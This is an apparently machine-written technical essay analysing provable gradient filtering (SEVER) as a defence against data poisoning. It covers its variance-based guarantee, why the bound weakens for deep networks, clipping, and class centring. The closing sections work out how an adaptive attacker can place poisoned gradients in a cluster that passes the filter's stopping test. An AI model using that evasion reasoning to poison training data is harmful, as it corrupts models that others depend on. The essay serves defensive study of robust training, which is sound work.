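# Why provable gradient filtering protects deep networks poorly against adaptive data poisoning

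## What gradient filtering does and what it guarantees

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds examples to a machine-learning model's training set, or alters examples already in it, so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. A taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cited in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), classifies poisoning as a training-time attack.

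The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) sorts the literature by the attacker's three main goals. An indiscriminate attack lowers the model's overall accuracy. A targeted attack changes the output on a few chosen inputs without changing the rest, which makes it harder to detect (*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, 2025). A backdoor attack trains the model to respond to a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image, and the model behaves normally on inputs without it.

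The contamination rate, written ε, is the fraction of the training set that the attacker controls. At ε = 0.01, the attacker controls one example in a hundred.

Gradient filtering is a defence that looks for signs of poisoning in the gradients used to train a model. The model has d parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and a loss that measures how badly it does on an example. The per-example gradient is the gradient of the loss on one training example with respect to all d parameters. It is a vector of d numbers that gives the direction in which that example's loss rises fastest. Gradient descent averages these vectors over many examples and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction, so a poisoned example can influence the model only through its contribution to the average.

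The covariance of the clean per-example gradients is a d × d matrix that gives their variance along any direction. Its top eigenvalue, σ², is the largest of these variances, so σ is the largest standard deviation of clean gradients in any direction. The gradient bias is the distance between the average gradient after filtering and the average clean gradient, and the defence is meant to keep it small. With a plain average, a single corrupted gradient can make the bias arbitrarily large. Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023) add in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* that no method can limit the bias without a known upper bound on the clean variance, which is why σ appears in every guarantee that follows.

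### Why the length of a gradient is not enough

The obvious defence, discarding examples whose gradients lie unusually far from the mean, works badly in high dimensions. Suppose clean gradients have standard deviation σ along each of d axes. Squared deviations add up over the axes, so a typical clean gradient lies about σ√d from the mean. An attacker who controls a fraction ε of the examples can place every poisoned gradient at this distance, all in the same direction. No poisoned gradient is then farther from the mean than an ordinary clean one, yet the average moves by about εσ√d. With a million parameters and 1% poison, that is 10σ.

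Along the one direction the attacker chose, though, each poison lies a thousand standard deviations from the mean. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) builds a defence on this observation. The paper notes that naive outlier removal tolerates contamination rates only of order 1/√d, which for a million parameters is about one example in a thousand. Its defence starts from the premise that poisons can do real damage only if their gradients are large and point systematically in some direction. Such gradients produce a large variance along that direction, so standard linear algebra can find the direction.

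### The algorithm

SEVER wraps around an ordinary training procedure and repeats five steps.

1. Train the model as usual on all the examples still in the set.
2. At the trained parameters, compute the gradient of every example and subtract the average gradient from each (this is "centring").
3. Stack the centred gradients as the rows of a matrix and compute its top right singular vector v. This is the direction in which the gradients vary most.
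4. Give each example a score, the square of its centred gradient's projection onto v.
5. If the average score is at most a constant times σ², stop and return the model. Otherwise remove examples with high scores and go back to step 1.

The average score in step 5 is simply the variance of the gradients along v, so the stopping test asks whether the gradients vary much more in their worst direction than clean gradients could. (The printed pseudocode compares the sum of the scores with a multiple of σ, and the units do not balance. The proof needs a threshold on the average score of order σ², and 12σ² suffices for the constants used there.)

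In the version with a proof, the algorithm draws a cutoff uniformly at random between zero and the highest score and discards every example at or above it. This randomness makes each example's chance of removal proportional to its score, so an example with half the top score is removed half the time. If the poisons together account for at least half of the total score, each round discards at least as many poisons as clean examples on average.

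Whenever the stopping test fails, the poisons account for at least half of the variance. If they have barely moved the average, clean examples can contribute only a few σ² of variance, and the rest must come from the poisons. If they have moved it a lot, they must lie much further from the new average than the clean examples do, because a few poisons have to balance many clean examples. The sum of squared distances is then larger for the poisons than for the clean examples.

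Diakonikolas and colleagues conclude that, with probability at least 9/10, the filter discards no more than a share 11ε of the data before it stops. The argument also requires at least two thirds of the examples to remain. The proof as written therefore covers contamination rates ε only up to 1/33, or about 3%, though nothing suggests that the method breaks down just above that rate.

### How far the remaining poison can move the average

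The filter may stop with some poisons still in the data. Its guarantee rests on an inequality that limits what the remaining poisons can do, and the inequality takes only a few lines to derive.

Suppose poison makes up a share ε of the examples that remain, and look at the gradients along a single direction. Let a be the mean of the clean gradients in that direction and b the mean of the poisoned ones. The variance of the whole set is the variance within the two groups plus a term for the gap between them:

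variance = (1 − ε) × (clean variance) + ε × (poison variance) + ε(1 − ε)(b − a)²

The first two terms cannot be negative. So if the variance in this direction is at most λ, then ε(1 − ε)(b − a)² ≤ λ, and the gap |b − a| is at most √(λ / (ε(1 − ε))). The mean of the whole set is (1 − ε)a + εb, which differs from the clean mean a by ε(b − a). Multiplying the limit on the gap by ε gives

shift of the mean ≤ √(ελ / (1 − ε))

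If the variance along v, the direction of greatest variance, is at most λ, then the variance in every other direction is also at most λ. One test along v therefore limits the shift in all d directions, and d does not appear in the bound.

Choudhary and colleagues report that earlier implementations of such filters stop when the variance falls below kσ², with k between √20 (about 4.47) and 9. If ε = 0.05 and λ = √20·σ², the lower end of that range, the shift is at most √(0.05 × 4.47 / 0.95)·σ, or about 0.49σ. At the upper end, it is at most about 0.69σ.

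In this worst case, shifting the mean by 0.49σ with 5% of the data requires poisons that average 9.7σ from the clean mean, and the stopping test still passes. These figures assume that clean gradients hardly vary along the attacker's direction, so the poisons can account for all the variance the test allows. If the clean gradients have their full variance σ² in that direction, the poisons can account for only the remainder, and the limits drop to 0.43σ for the shift and 8.6σ for the distance. The filter therefore limits the poisons' combined effect on the mean but lets individual examples lie far from it.

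The limit depends on the square root of the contamination rate, so cutting the poison from 5% to 1% lowers it only from 0.49σ to 0.21σ. That is still far better than the 10σ the attacker in the earlier example could achieve at 1% contamination, when the only defense was a check on length. Diakonikolas and colleagues say they would prefer an error closer to proportional to ε, but the known methods that beat the square root need either strong assumptions about the shape of the data, such as a Gaussian distribution, or a lot of computation.

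Inequalities of this kind are common in robust statistics. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) gives one as a "certificate" for the mean and says that it or a variant is a key result in all known algorithms for robust mean estimation. Its bound on the shift is of order √(ελ), where λ is the variance in excess of the clean variance, plus a term for how much the clean sample's own statistics may vary. The proof in *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2022) splits the data into a clean and a corrupted part, as above.

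The filter also discards some clean examples, which shifts the average too. The same inequality bounds this shift when applied to the clean set as a mixture of kept and discarded examples, with total variance at most σ². Losing a share δ of the clean examples shifts their mean by at most σ√(δ / (1 − δ)), or about 0.23σ for a loss of 5%. Both sources of gradient bias are of order σ√ε as long as the filter does not discard much more than an ε share, which the 11ε limit ensures.

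### The theorem

Let L(w) be the expected loss of the model with parameters w on clean data, that is, the average over the whole distribution from which the clean examples come. The attacker may inspect the clean sample and replace any ε share of it with anything. Theorem 2.1 of *Sever* then assumes that at least a share 1 − ε of the training examples form a "good" set with two properties, at every parameter setting w in the region that training may search:

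- the covariance of the good examples' gradients is at most σ² in every direction;
- the average gradient of the good examples lies within σ√ε of the gradient of L.

Under these conditions, with probability at least 9/10, SEVER returns parameters at which the gradient of L has size at most γ + O(σ√ε). Here γ is the error of the training procedure itself, which may stop slightly short of a point where the average gradient is zero. The O(·) hides a constant that does not depend on d. (If the search region has a boundary, the statement concerns only directions that stay inside it.)

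The theorem means that SEVER finds an approximate critical point of the clean loss, a point where the average gradient over the clean data is close to zero. The average gradient over the surviving data is close to zero because training has stopped, and it is within O(σ√ε) of the clean average because the filter has stopped. The clean average is therefore also close to zero, so further training on clean data would move the model only slightly at first.

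A critical point need not be a good model. To get from one to the other, Diakonikolas and colleagues assume that L is convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no separate valleys. Call the best parameters w* and let r be the radius of the search region. If L is convex,

L(w) − L(w*) = O((σ√ε + γ)·r)

and if L is also strongly convex, with curvature at least ξ in every direction,

L(w) − L(w*) = O((εσ² + γ²) / ξ)

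Along a straight line from w to w*, the slope of a convex loss never decreases. If the slope is small at both ends, it is therefore small throughout, and the total change in loss is at most the steepest slope times the distance. With strong convexity, the slope must increase by at least ξ per unit of distance, so two points with small slopes must be close together, and the difference in loss shrinks with the square of the gradient error. In this best case, halving the poison halves the bound on the extra loss.

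Common linear models meet the covariance condition easily. In logistic regression and the support vector machine (a linear classifier that penalises examples on the wrong side of its boundary or too close to it), each example's gradient is its feature vector times a number between −1 and 1. The features therefore limit the spread of the gradients, whatever the parameters are. Linear regression is a little harder, because the gradient is the feature vector times the prediction error, and its variance grows with the squared distance from w*. In that case, running SEVER repeatedly in a shrinking search region gives final parameters within O(√ε) of the best ones.

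For logistic regression and support vector machines, the proven limit on extra loss is weaker, of order ε^(1/4) up to logarithmic factors. With 1% of the data poisoned, ε^(1/4) is about 0.32, before multiplying by any constant. A support vector machine that outputs zero for every input has a loss of exactly 1, so the bound is loose even for linear models.

### Filtering at every step

SEVER filters gradients only after training has converged. *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation* (Prasad, Suggala and colleagues, 2018) instead replaces the average gradient at every training step with a robust estimate. The estimator also works differently from SEVER's filter. It first removes gross outliers, then uses singular value decomposition to divide the space into two halves. It takes the ordinary mean in the half where the gradients vary least and repeats the procedure on the other half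 until one dimension remains. With plenty of data, its error is of order σ√(ε log d). For a million parameters, the √(log d) factor is about 3.7, so the error depends only weakly on the dimension.

Prasad and colleagues assume a strongly convex loss. Under that assumption, each step shrinks the distance to the best parameters by a constant factor, and the gradient errors add up to no more than a fixed multiple of the error in one step. In their simulated regressions, the parameter error grew in proportion to ε but did not grow with the dimension. But once the contamination was high enough, the method never left its starting point. In *On the Benefits of Accelerated Optimization in Robust and Private Estimation*, Marchis and Loh (2025) added momentum to this kind of scheme, mainly to deal with heavy-tailed data, and found that it reduces the number of steps on strongly convex problems by only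 a constant factor.

An appendix to *Sever* also gives a version that filters at every step. It reaches the same O(σ√ε) error under a milder assumption, which lets the good set differ from one parameter setting to the next. *Sever* still favors filtering between training runs, because a per-step filter has to process the entire dataset at every update and keeps no record of the examples it has already rejected. Filtering between runs took only a handful of training runs in practice.

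### What SEVER achieved in tests

Diakonikolas and colleagues say SEVER can handle non-convex models such as neural networks, but they report experiments only on linear models, namely ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large parameters) and support vector machines.

The tested procedure was also simpler than the one the proof covers. Each round removed a fixed share of the examples, those with the highest scores, and the procedure stopped after a fixed number of rounds. For ridge regression, it ran four rounds and removed a share ε/2 in each. The defender therefore had to know ε, and training ended without the variance check that the proof depends on. For classification, the authors centred and filtered the gradients separately within each class, which improved the results.

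The attack on ridge regression sets the poisons' features and responses so that their gradients exactly cancel the clean gradients at w = 0. The best fit to the mixed data is then a model that predicts zero for everything. Two further numbers were tuned so that the poisons looked ordinary to rival defences, which removed examples with a large loss, long gradients or unusual features. On a drug-discovery dataset of 4,084 compounds with 410 features, and with 10% poison, SEVER reached a mean squared error of 1.42, against 1.51 to 2.33 for the rivals and 1.23 on clean data. Most of the rivals did worse than no defence, because they removed mostly good examples and so raised the poison's share of the remaining data. The poisons' scores were in the middle of the clean examples' scores under the rival defences, but far out in the tail under SEVER.

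SEVER was tested on support vector machines against an existing attack algorithm designed to evade common outlier detectors, using a range of attack settings. On simulated data with up to 3% poison, the worst attack raised SEVER's test error to 9.05%, from 5.8% on clean data. A defence that removed high-loss examples had a test error above 30% with only 1.5% poison.

The spam data came from Enron corporate emails and had 4,137 training messages with 5,116 features. The table gives the worst test error over all attack settings.

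| Enron spam data | SEVER | Other defences |
|---|---|---|
| No poison | 3% (no defence needed) | 3% (no defence needed) |
| 1% poison, two rounds | 7.34% | 13.43–20.48% |
| 3% poison, two rounds | 13.53% | higher than SEVER |

Six of the 48 attacks at 3% poison explain the last row. SEVER's error never passed 7% on the other 42, but these six raised it much higher. In those six, the first model classified much of the poison correctly. A support vector machine's loss is exactly zero on an example that lies safely on the correct side of the boundary, so these poisons had zero gradient and the filter could not detect them. After the filter removed the other poisons and the model retrained, the boundary moved. The hidden poisons were now on the wrong side, and their scores rose sharply, but the filter had already finished its two rounds. With a third round, all six attacks ended at an error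 of 7.4% or less.

This is good evidence for linear models, although the SEVER paper did not test an attack that shapes each poisoned point to keep its projection onto v small. The six hard cases on the Enron data got past two rounds of filtering without that design. The paper did pick out the settings that hurt SEVER most, and in one ridge regression test it tuned the attack's two parameters against SEVER directly.

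### What a deep network would have to satisfy

The guarantee is a chain of argument, and it carries over to a deep network only if four premises hold there.

1. The covariance of clean gradients is bounded. Clean per-example gradients must vary by at most σ in every direction, at every parameter setting that training may visit, and σ must be modest, because the error bound is proportional to it.
2. There are enough examples. The average gradient over the clean training data must lie within σ√ε of the gradient of the expected loss, also at every parameter setting, and the number of examples this takes grows with the number of parameters.
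3. The computation is affordable. The defender needs a separate gradient for every example, and then the direction of greatest variance among them, in a space with as many dimensions as the model has parameters.
4. A small gradient bias implies small harm. For linear models convexity supplies this step, by turning a nearly flat clean loss into a nearly optimal model. The loss of a deep network is not convex, so the theorem leads to an approximate critical point and stops there.

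## Gradient covariance in deep networks and the size of the bound

SEVER's guarantee limits the gradient bias to a constant times σ√ε. This bound is independent of dimension in the sense that it has no factor of d, but it is proportional to σ, so it isn't necessarily small. Choudhary and colleagues often omit σ from such bounds because it is constant for a given distribution, though they note that it may depend on d. Omitting it does little harm for a linear model with well-scaled features, but for a deep network, the size of σ determines whether the bound is informative.

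### What makes σ large

Papyan (2020), in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, writes the gradient of a classifier's cross-entropy loss on one example as Jᵀ(p − y), where p lists the probabilities that the network assigns to the classes, y has a 1 for the labelled class and 0 elsewhere, and J holds the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters. The length of the error p − y is at most √2, but J has no such limit. In logistic regression, J contains only the example's features, so the features alone limit σ. In a deep network, J also depends on the parameters, so training can make it grow.

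σ can grow with the network's width. The gradient for a weight in the last layer is the output error times the activation of one hidden unit. Suppose there are m hidden units with activations around 1, and the error varies between examples with standard deviation s. The gradients then vary with standard deviation s√m along the direction that weights all the units equally, so going from 100 units to 10,000 raises σ tenfold. Depth can raise σ even more, because backpropagation multiplies by one matrix per layer. If each layer makes the signal 10% larger, fifty layers make it 117 times larger. With a squared-error loss, the error term is also unbounded, so σ rises with the loss.

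Normalisation layers and careful initialisation are used partly to prevent such growth. The size of σ matters only relative to the length of the clean average gradient. Multiplying the loss by ten multiplies both by ten, so their ratio doesn't change. In the width example, both also grow by the same factor, √m.

### One σ for the whole search region

Theorem 2.1 requires a single σ that holds at every parameter setting in the search region. In a toy network with logistic loss and ten layers of one weight each, all equal to t, the gradient for any one weight is the error times the input times t⁹. Doubling t therefore multiplies the gradients of misclassified examples by at least 2⁹ = 512. With squared error, the output error grows as t¹⁰ once t is large, so the gradients grow as t¹⁹ and doubling t multiplies them by more than 500,000. A bounded search region keeps σ finite, but σ must still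 be large enough for the parameter setting where the gradient covariance is largest.

An appendix to *Sever* relaxes the condition by letting σ grow in proportion to the distance from the best parameters w\*. This suits linear regression, but a linear bound can stay above t⁹ over a bounded region only if its slope is very large. A deep network also has no single w\*, since reordering the hidden units of a layer gives another equally good optimum.

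The proof uses the covariance condition only where the filter runs, at the parameters that each training run returns. But the poison influences where training ends, and Diakonikolas and colleagues let the attacker inspect the clean data before choosing the poison. The condition therefore has to hold wherever poisoned training could end, and checking σ along the path of clean training does not establish that.

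The algorithm also takes σ as an input. Setting it too high lets more poison through, while setting it too low makes the stopping test fail even on clean data, so the filter keeps deleting good examples. Choudhary and colleagues suggest estimating σ from a small clean sample, which raises the separate problem of estimating a covariance from few examples. In a deep network, the estimate would also become outdated as training proceeds.

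### When the bound is empty

The signal-to-spread ratio is |g|/σ, where |g| is the length of the clean average gradient. If σ = 10, |g| = 1 and ε = 0.01, the ratio is 0.1 and σ√ε = 10 × 0.1 = 1, which equals |g|. Even with a constant of 1 in front, the bound therefore permits a bias that cancels the gradient completely.

The stopping test would not catch this. To bring the average to zero, the 1% of poisoned gradients must average −99 along the direction in which the clean ones average +1. They sit 100 units, or 10σ, from the clean mean and add 0.01 × 0.99 × 100² = 99 to the variance. If the clean gradients already have their full variance of 100 in that direction, the total is about 198, or 1.98σ². Implementations of the kind described earlier stop at a variance of 4.47σ² or more, so the test passes with plenty of room. (SEVER as its authors ran it, removing a fixed share of the top-scoring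 examples, might well delete poisons at 10σ. But then the proof is not what protects the model.)

If the constant in the bound is 1, the poison can cancel the gradient once the poisoned fraction ε reaches the square of the signal-to-spread ratio. That threshold is 1% of examples for a ratio of 0.1 and 0.01% for a ratio of 0.01.

The theorem's conclusion can even be satisfied without any training. The theorem guarantees parameters at which the norm of the clean average gradient is at most a constant times σ√ε, where σ comes from the worst point in the region, and the untrained network may already meet that condition.

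### What the gradient noise scale measures

Researchers have measured something close to the signal-to-spread ratio for a different purpose. The gradient noise scale, which McCandlish and colleagues introduced in 2018 to help choose batch sizes, is

B = tr(Σ) / |g|²

where Σ is the gradient covariance and tr(Σ) is its trace, the sum of its eigenvalues. The trace is the average squared distance of a per-example gradient from the mean. σ² is only the largest of the eigenvalues in that sum, so the trace can exceed it by a factor anywhere between 1 and d.

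Papers report the trace because it takes little compute to estimate. The average gradient over n examples has an expected squared length of |g|² + tr(Σ)/n, so measuring the squared length at two batch sizes gives two equations that can be solved for |g|² and tr(Σ). *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) does this for language models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, using batches of 1 and 64 and averaging over 4,096 batches of unseen text. Because the method uses only lengths, it can't show how the variance is distributed across directions.

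Let r = tr(Σ)/σ², roughly the number of directions that share the variance. Then σ/|g| = √(B/r), and the bound (again with a constant of 1) is vacuous once ε reaches r/B. Calculating this contamination limit from the noise scale therefore also requires measuring r.

*OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public set of measurements, with the noise scale recorded throughout 433 training runs on models from 11 million to 1 billion parameters. The noise scale reached a million tokens for GPT-style language models, tens of thousands of images for ResNet image classifiers, and hundreds of images for diffusion models (which generate images). The table converts illustrative values from those ranges into the contamination rate at which the bound becomes empty, for three guesses at r. For the language model, it assumes sequences of 1,024 tokens, so a million tokens is about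 1,000 sequences.

| Model | Noise scale B | r = 1 | r = 10 | r = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 20,000 images | 0.005% | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| Language model | 1,000 sequences | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| Diffusion model | 300 images | 0.3% | 3% | 33% |

A filter that stops at 4.47σ² divides these limits by about 4.5. The image classifier does badly at 1% poison in every column, while the diffusion model may be fine. The figures also make the theorem look stronger than it is, because they use the gradient spread at the parameters that training visits.

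Aach and colleagues found that the noise scale rises as the loss falls. A simple model shows why this should happen. Suppose the network has fitted most of the clean data, so those examples have zero gradient, and the remaining share q produces gradients of length ℓ, all in the same direction. The average gradient has length qℓ and the standard deviation is ℓ√(q(1 − q)), so the signal-to-spread ratio is about √q for small q. The bound therefore becomes vacuous at ε ≈ q, when there are about as many poisoned examples as clean ones the model has yet to learn, and late in training that number may be very small.

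Model size seems to matter less. When the initial weights and learning rates were scaled to the width, networks of different widths had roughly the same noise scale at the same loss, and the larger ones reached higher values mainly because they reached lower losses. This is some evidence that scale alone doesn't make the ratio much worse, though the result concerns the trace, and r could still change with width. Training settings also matter. In one GPT example, raising the learning rate by factors of 8 and 16 changed the measured noise scale by nearly an order of magnitude.

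*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), a report on training language models, warns that the noise scale can be orders of magnitude smaller than the directly measured critical batch size, beyond which larger batches stop helping. This is a serious problem when choosing a batch size, but it matters much less here because the quantity of interest is the noise scale itself, the ratio of trace to squared average gradient.

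### Which directions carry the variance

The missing quantity, r, depends on the shape of the spectrum, the full set of eigenvalues. Papyan describes a recurring pattern in classifiers with C classes, where most eigenvalues form a continuous bulk near zero. About C(C − 1) eigenvalues lie above the bulk, C − 1 are larger still, and one lies above all the rest. With ten classes, these three groups contain about 90, 9 and 1 eigenvalues.

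Papyan traced each group to a cause by removing one component of the matrix at a time and checking which eigenvalues disappeared. The largest eigenvalue comes from the overall mean gradient, and the next C − 1 come from differences between the class means. The group of C(C − 1) eigenvalues comes from pairs of an actual class and a possible alternative, and the bulk comes from variation among examples within each pair.

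The gradient matrix in Papyan's analysis differs from SEVER's covariance, so the pattern does not transfer directly. Papyan's matrix is the Fisher information matrix, which averages over all possible labels, weighted by the model's probabilities, and does not subtract the mean. Papyan's earlier paper, *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum* (2019), criticises previous work for calling an uncentred second moment the covariance of gradients. SEVER subtracts the mean, which removes the component behind the largest eigenvalue but leaves the differences between the class means. Papyan also reports that Jastrzębski and colleagues measured the covariance of gradients in 2020 and found a bulk with outliers there too.

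Class structure lowers the signal-to-spread ratio. If two classes of equal size have mean gradients m and −m, these cancel in the average, so the signal is zero, but they add |m|² to the variance along m. A network can therefore be close to a critical point while the mean gradients of its classes are still large and point in different directions.

In *Spectral Lens*, Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026) computed a transformer's gradient on each of 512 held-out text sequences, one weight matrix at a time, and examined the singular values of the stacked gradients. How strongly the gradients concentrated in a few directions depended on the architecture. Replacing full attention with a sliding window changed this concentration more sharply than it changed the network's activations. The concentration and the shape of the tail of the singular values also varied with the weight matrix.

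These spectra do not give σ either. The largest variance in the whole network is at least as large as the largest in any one weight matrix, so a single matrix can understate σ. Liu and colleagues also left the mean in, which can only raise the top singular value, so their spectra could understate or overstate σ. *Muon Under Gradient Noise and the Limits of Orthogonalization Near Optima* (2026), which used gradients from six hidden matrices of a frozen transformer, describes real gradient noise as anisotropic (unequal across directions) and non-Gaussian. Because the noise is non-Gaussian, the sharper guarantees that depend on Gaussian data do not apply.

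Diakonikolas and colleagues write that SEVER's main assumption is that "the top singular value of the gradients of the data is small". This appeared to hold on their datasets, but they add that practitioners commonly meet "a few large singular values, together with many small singular values", and they wanted a version of SEVER that could exploit such a spectrum. In the version with a proof, σ has to reflect the largest singular value, even if the attacker prefers a direction in which clean gradients hardly vary.

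### Centring by class

If differences between class means inflate σ, the obvious remedy is to subtract each class's mean and filter the classes separately, as the SEVER experiments did. This removes the between-class part of the total covariance and leaves the within-class part.

Some structured variation remains after the average gradient of each class is subtracted. The error p − y can be written as a sum over the wrong classes, each weighted by the probability the network gives it. A photograph of a cat that the network partly mistakes for a dog therefore has a different gradient from one that it partly mistakes for a deer, and subtracting the same average cat gradient from both leaves that difference unchanged.

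The attacker can also put all the poison in one class. With ten equal classes, 1% poison overall becomes about 10% of the chosen class, and the limit on the bias in that class's average rises from 0.1σ to 0.32σ, where σ is now the within-class spread. The overall average moves by only a tenth of that, but a targeted attacker may care about just one class. The proof's limit of about 3% contamination now applies to each class separately, which corresponds to about 0.3% overall when all the poison is in one class. In their spam experiments, where the classes were very unequal, Diakonikolas and colleagues raised the share of examples removed in case the smaller class held all the poison.

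It is not clear what a class would be for a language model. The model predicts each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries, and one training sequence contains many such predictions.

### Clipping and normalising

Clipping shortens any per-example gradient longer than a chosen length c to length c, without changing its direction. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, studied clipping with added noise as a poisoning defence because poisons tend to have longer gradients than clean examples. The results were mixed. In tests on images of clothing, the difference in length was larger when they retrained an already trained model, because the clean gradients had become small.

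Clipping gradients to length at most c keeps σ at or below c at every parameter setting, in any network. The theorem's covariance assumption therefore holds across the whole search region.

Clipping also makes the filter partly redundant. When no clean or poisoned gradient is longer than c, poison can move a plain average by at most 2εc, which is 0.02c at 1% poison. The filter's bound with σ = c is 0.1c, five times as large. The filter's bound is smaller only if σ after clipping is below 2c√ε, or 0.2c in this example, which can happen when the variance is spread over many directions.

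Clipping also changes the average the defender is trying to protect, which is the larger difficulty. The table uses three invented sets of clean gradients. In the first, every gradient has a length of about 100 and the variance is spread equally across 100 directions. In the other two, the gradients are one-dimensional.

| Clean gradients | Clip at | Average | σ | Signal-to-spread ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
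| All about 100 long, 100 directions | 10 | 1 → 0.1 | 10 → 1 | 0.1 → 0.1 |
| 99% are 1; the rest are half −100, half +100 | 1 | 0.99 → 0.99 | 10 → 0.14 | 0.1 → 7 |
| 90% are −1; 10% are +19 | 1 | 1 → −0.8 | 6 → 0.6 | 0.17 → 1.3 |

The first row uses the σ and average gradient from the earlier example. Clipping reduces both tenfold, so 1% poison can still cancel the gradient. This happens whenever the gradients all have similar lengths, because clipping then amounts to rescaling them.

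Clipping works as intended in the second row, where the long gradients are pure noise that cancels out and shortening them improves the ratio by a factor of 70.

The ratio in the third row looks good, but clipping has changed the sign of the average, so a training step now moves in the wrong direction even with no attacker present. The sign had been set by the long gradients, which came from a minority of examples that the model still handled badly. Hard or rare examples may well have the same effect late in training. A small gradient bias relative to the clipped average is then of little use, because the clipped average is far from the gradient of the loss.

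Normalising goes further by rescaling every gradient to the same length. The length of p − y reflects how wrong the model is about an example, and normalising discards that information, so an example the model has almost fitted counts as much as one it gets completely wrong. A point where the average of the normalised gradients is zero may not be a critical point of the original loss, so Theorem 2.1 no longer supports the intended conclusion.

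Whether clipping helps thus depends on what the long gradients contain. The noise-scale figures don't measure this, so a defender would have to compare the clipped and unclipped average gradients on data known to be clean, at several stages of training.

### Learning better-behaved features

Diakonikolas and colleagues say that SEVER performs best when the features have small covariance and strong predictive power, as when many roughly independent features each help to predict the answer. They suggest that the defender train a neural network to produce such features, freeze it, and apply SEVER to a linear model on top.

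This restores many of the theorem's conditions. Freezing the features fixes J, so a logistic model's gradients are again bounded for any top-layer parameters. The defender can also use clean data to rescale the features to unit variance in every direction, which keeps σ at or below about 1. Predictive features keep the signal large. At the start of training, a binary logistic model assigns probability 1/2 to every example, so an example's gradient is its feature vector times +1/2 or −1/2, depending on its label. If a feature equals +1 for one class and −1 for the other, every example has the same gradient along it, so the signal there is 1/2 and the spread is zero.

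However, the SEVER paper acknowledges that the features themselves must come from robust training. It suggests learning them on a dataset known to be free of poison and hoping that they are useful on other data from the same application. Only a defender who has such a dataset can do this. The guarantee also covers only the linear layer, so it does not apply to poison in the data used to train the frozen network.

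## Poisons that stay within the spread of clean gradients

When σ is modest, as it is for a linear model on well-scaled frozen features, the bound of order σ√ε usefully limits the worst case. Ordinary poison may fall far short of that bound. How close an attack comes to it depends on what the attacker knows about the defence and how freely the attacker can choose the poisoned gradients.

### What an adaptive attacker knows and controls

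An adaptive attacker knows the clean training data, the model, the training procedure, and the defender's filter and threshold. The attacker designs the poison so that its gradients stay inside the clean gradient envelope, the range of gradients that a filter tuned to clean data keeps. SEVER's theorem covers this attacker, because the proof by Diakonikolas and colleagues does not assume that the filter is secret.

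The 9/10 success probability assumes that the attacker cannot predict the filter's random seed. It is calculated over the random cutoffs, which the filter draws after the attacker has fixed the data. An attacker who could predict the cutoffs might arrange the data so that a low cutoff discards many clean examples. The limit on the shift of the mean would still hold as long as poison made up a small share of the remaining data, because that limit follows from the variance test alone.

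An attack that is not adaptive may ruin an undefended model and still be easy to filter out. Hong and colleagues expected the gradients of indiscriminate poison to be much longer than clean ones and to point in the opposite direction, which would make the poison very easy to detect. They assumed the attackers knew the data, the model and the training algorithm but were not trying to get past a filter.

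In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) study an intermediate case, in which the attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defence. The attacker balances the damage done by the poison against a general measure of how suspicious it looks. The researchers call this attack stealthy and acknowledge that it may do less damage than one designed for a known defence.

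The attacker's control over the gradients matters as much as its knowledge. In ordinary data poisoning, the attacker chooses inputs and labels once, before training, and the model determines their gradients. A filter that runs at every training step then tests the same poisons at thousands of parameter settings, and the poisons must pass most of these tests. In federated learning, where users compute gradients on their own devices and send them to a server, a malicious user can send any vector, and a new one at each step. Such an attack is called Byzantine, and Choudhary and colleagues' HiDRA is an example. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) proposes removing gradient outliers as a defence in both settings, and assumes a fully adaptive adversary.

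### A cluster that passes the test

For an attacker with direct control of gradients, the bound is nearly tight. Take a direction u in which the clean gradients have their full variance σ², and put a share ε of all gradients in a tight cluster at distance D from the clean mean along u. The variance along u is then

(1 − ε)σ² + ε(1 − ε)D²

and no other direction has a larger one. With 5% poison and a stopping threshold of 4.47σ², the farthest cluster that passes lies at D = 8.6σ and shifts the mean by 0.43σ, almost 90% of the 0.49σ ceiling set by the mean-shift inequality. If the clean gradients did not vary along u at all, a cluster could reach the ceiling exactly, so a sharper proof can't lower it for this test.

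The cluster does not stand out by its distance from the mean. If clean gradients spread equally over a million dimensions, a typical one lies 1,000σ from the mean. Poisons with no spread would lie unusually close to the mean, but an attacker can give them the same spread as clean gradients in every direction except u. Their typical distance is then √(1,000² + 8.6²)·σ, or about 1,000.04σ.

A defender who plotted the projections onto u would see the poisons as a cluster. Their scores are about 67σ², while clean examples average 1.2σ². The stopping test still passes because it uses only the average score over all examples, which is 4.47σ².

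### The cost of a stricter threshold

The obvious response is to lower the threshold. The table gives the same calculation for several thresholds, again with 5% poison and clean variance σ² along u. The last column gives the expected share of clean examples among those removed, assuming the randomised cutoff and a variance just above the threshold.

| Threshold | Farthest cluster that passes | Shift of the mean | Clean share of removals |
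|---|---|---|---|
| 9σ² | 13.0σ | 0.65σ | 15% |
| 4.47σ² | 8.6σ | 0.43σ | 25% |
| 2σ² | 4.7σ | 0.24σ | 50% |
| 1.5σ² | 3.4σ | 0.17σ | 65% |
| 1.1σ² | 1.8σ | 0.09σ | 87% |

Below about 2σ², the filter removes more clean examples than poisoned ones on average, and the argument that limits SEVER's total losses no longer works. A threshold of 1.1σ² also leaves almost no room for error in σ, because clean data alone fails the test if the true standard deviation is 10% above the defender's estimate.

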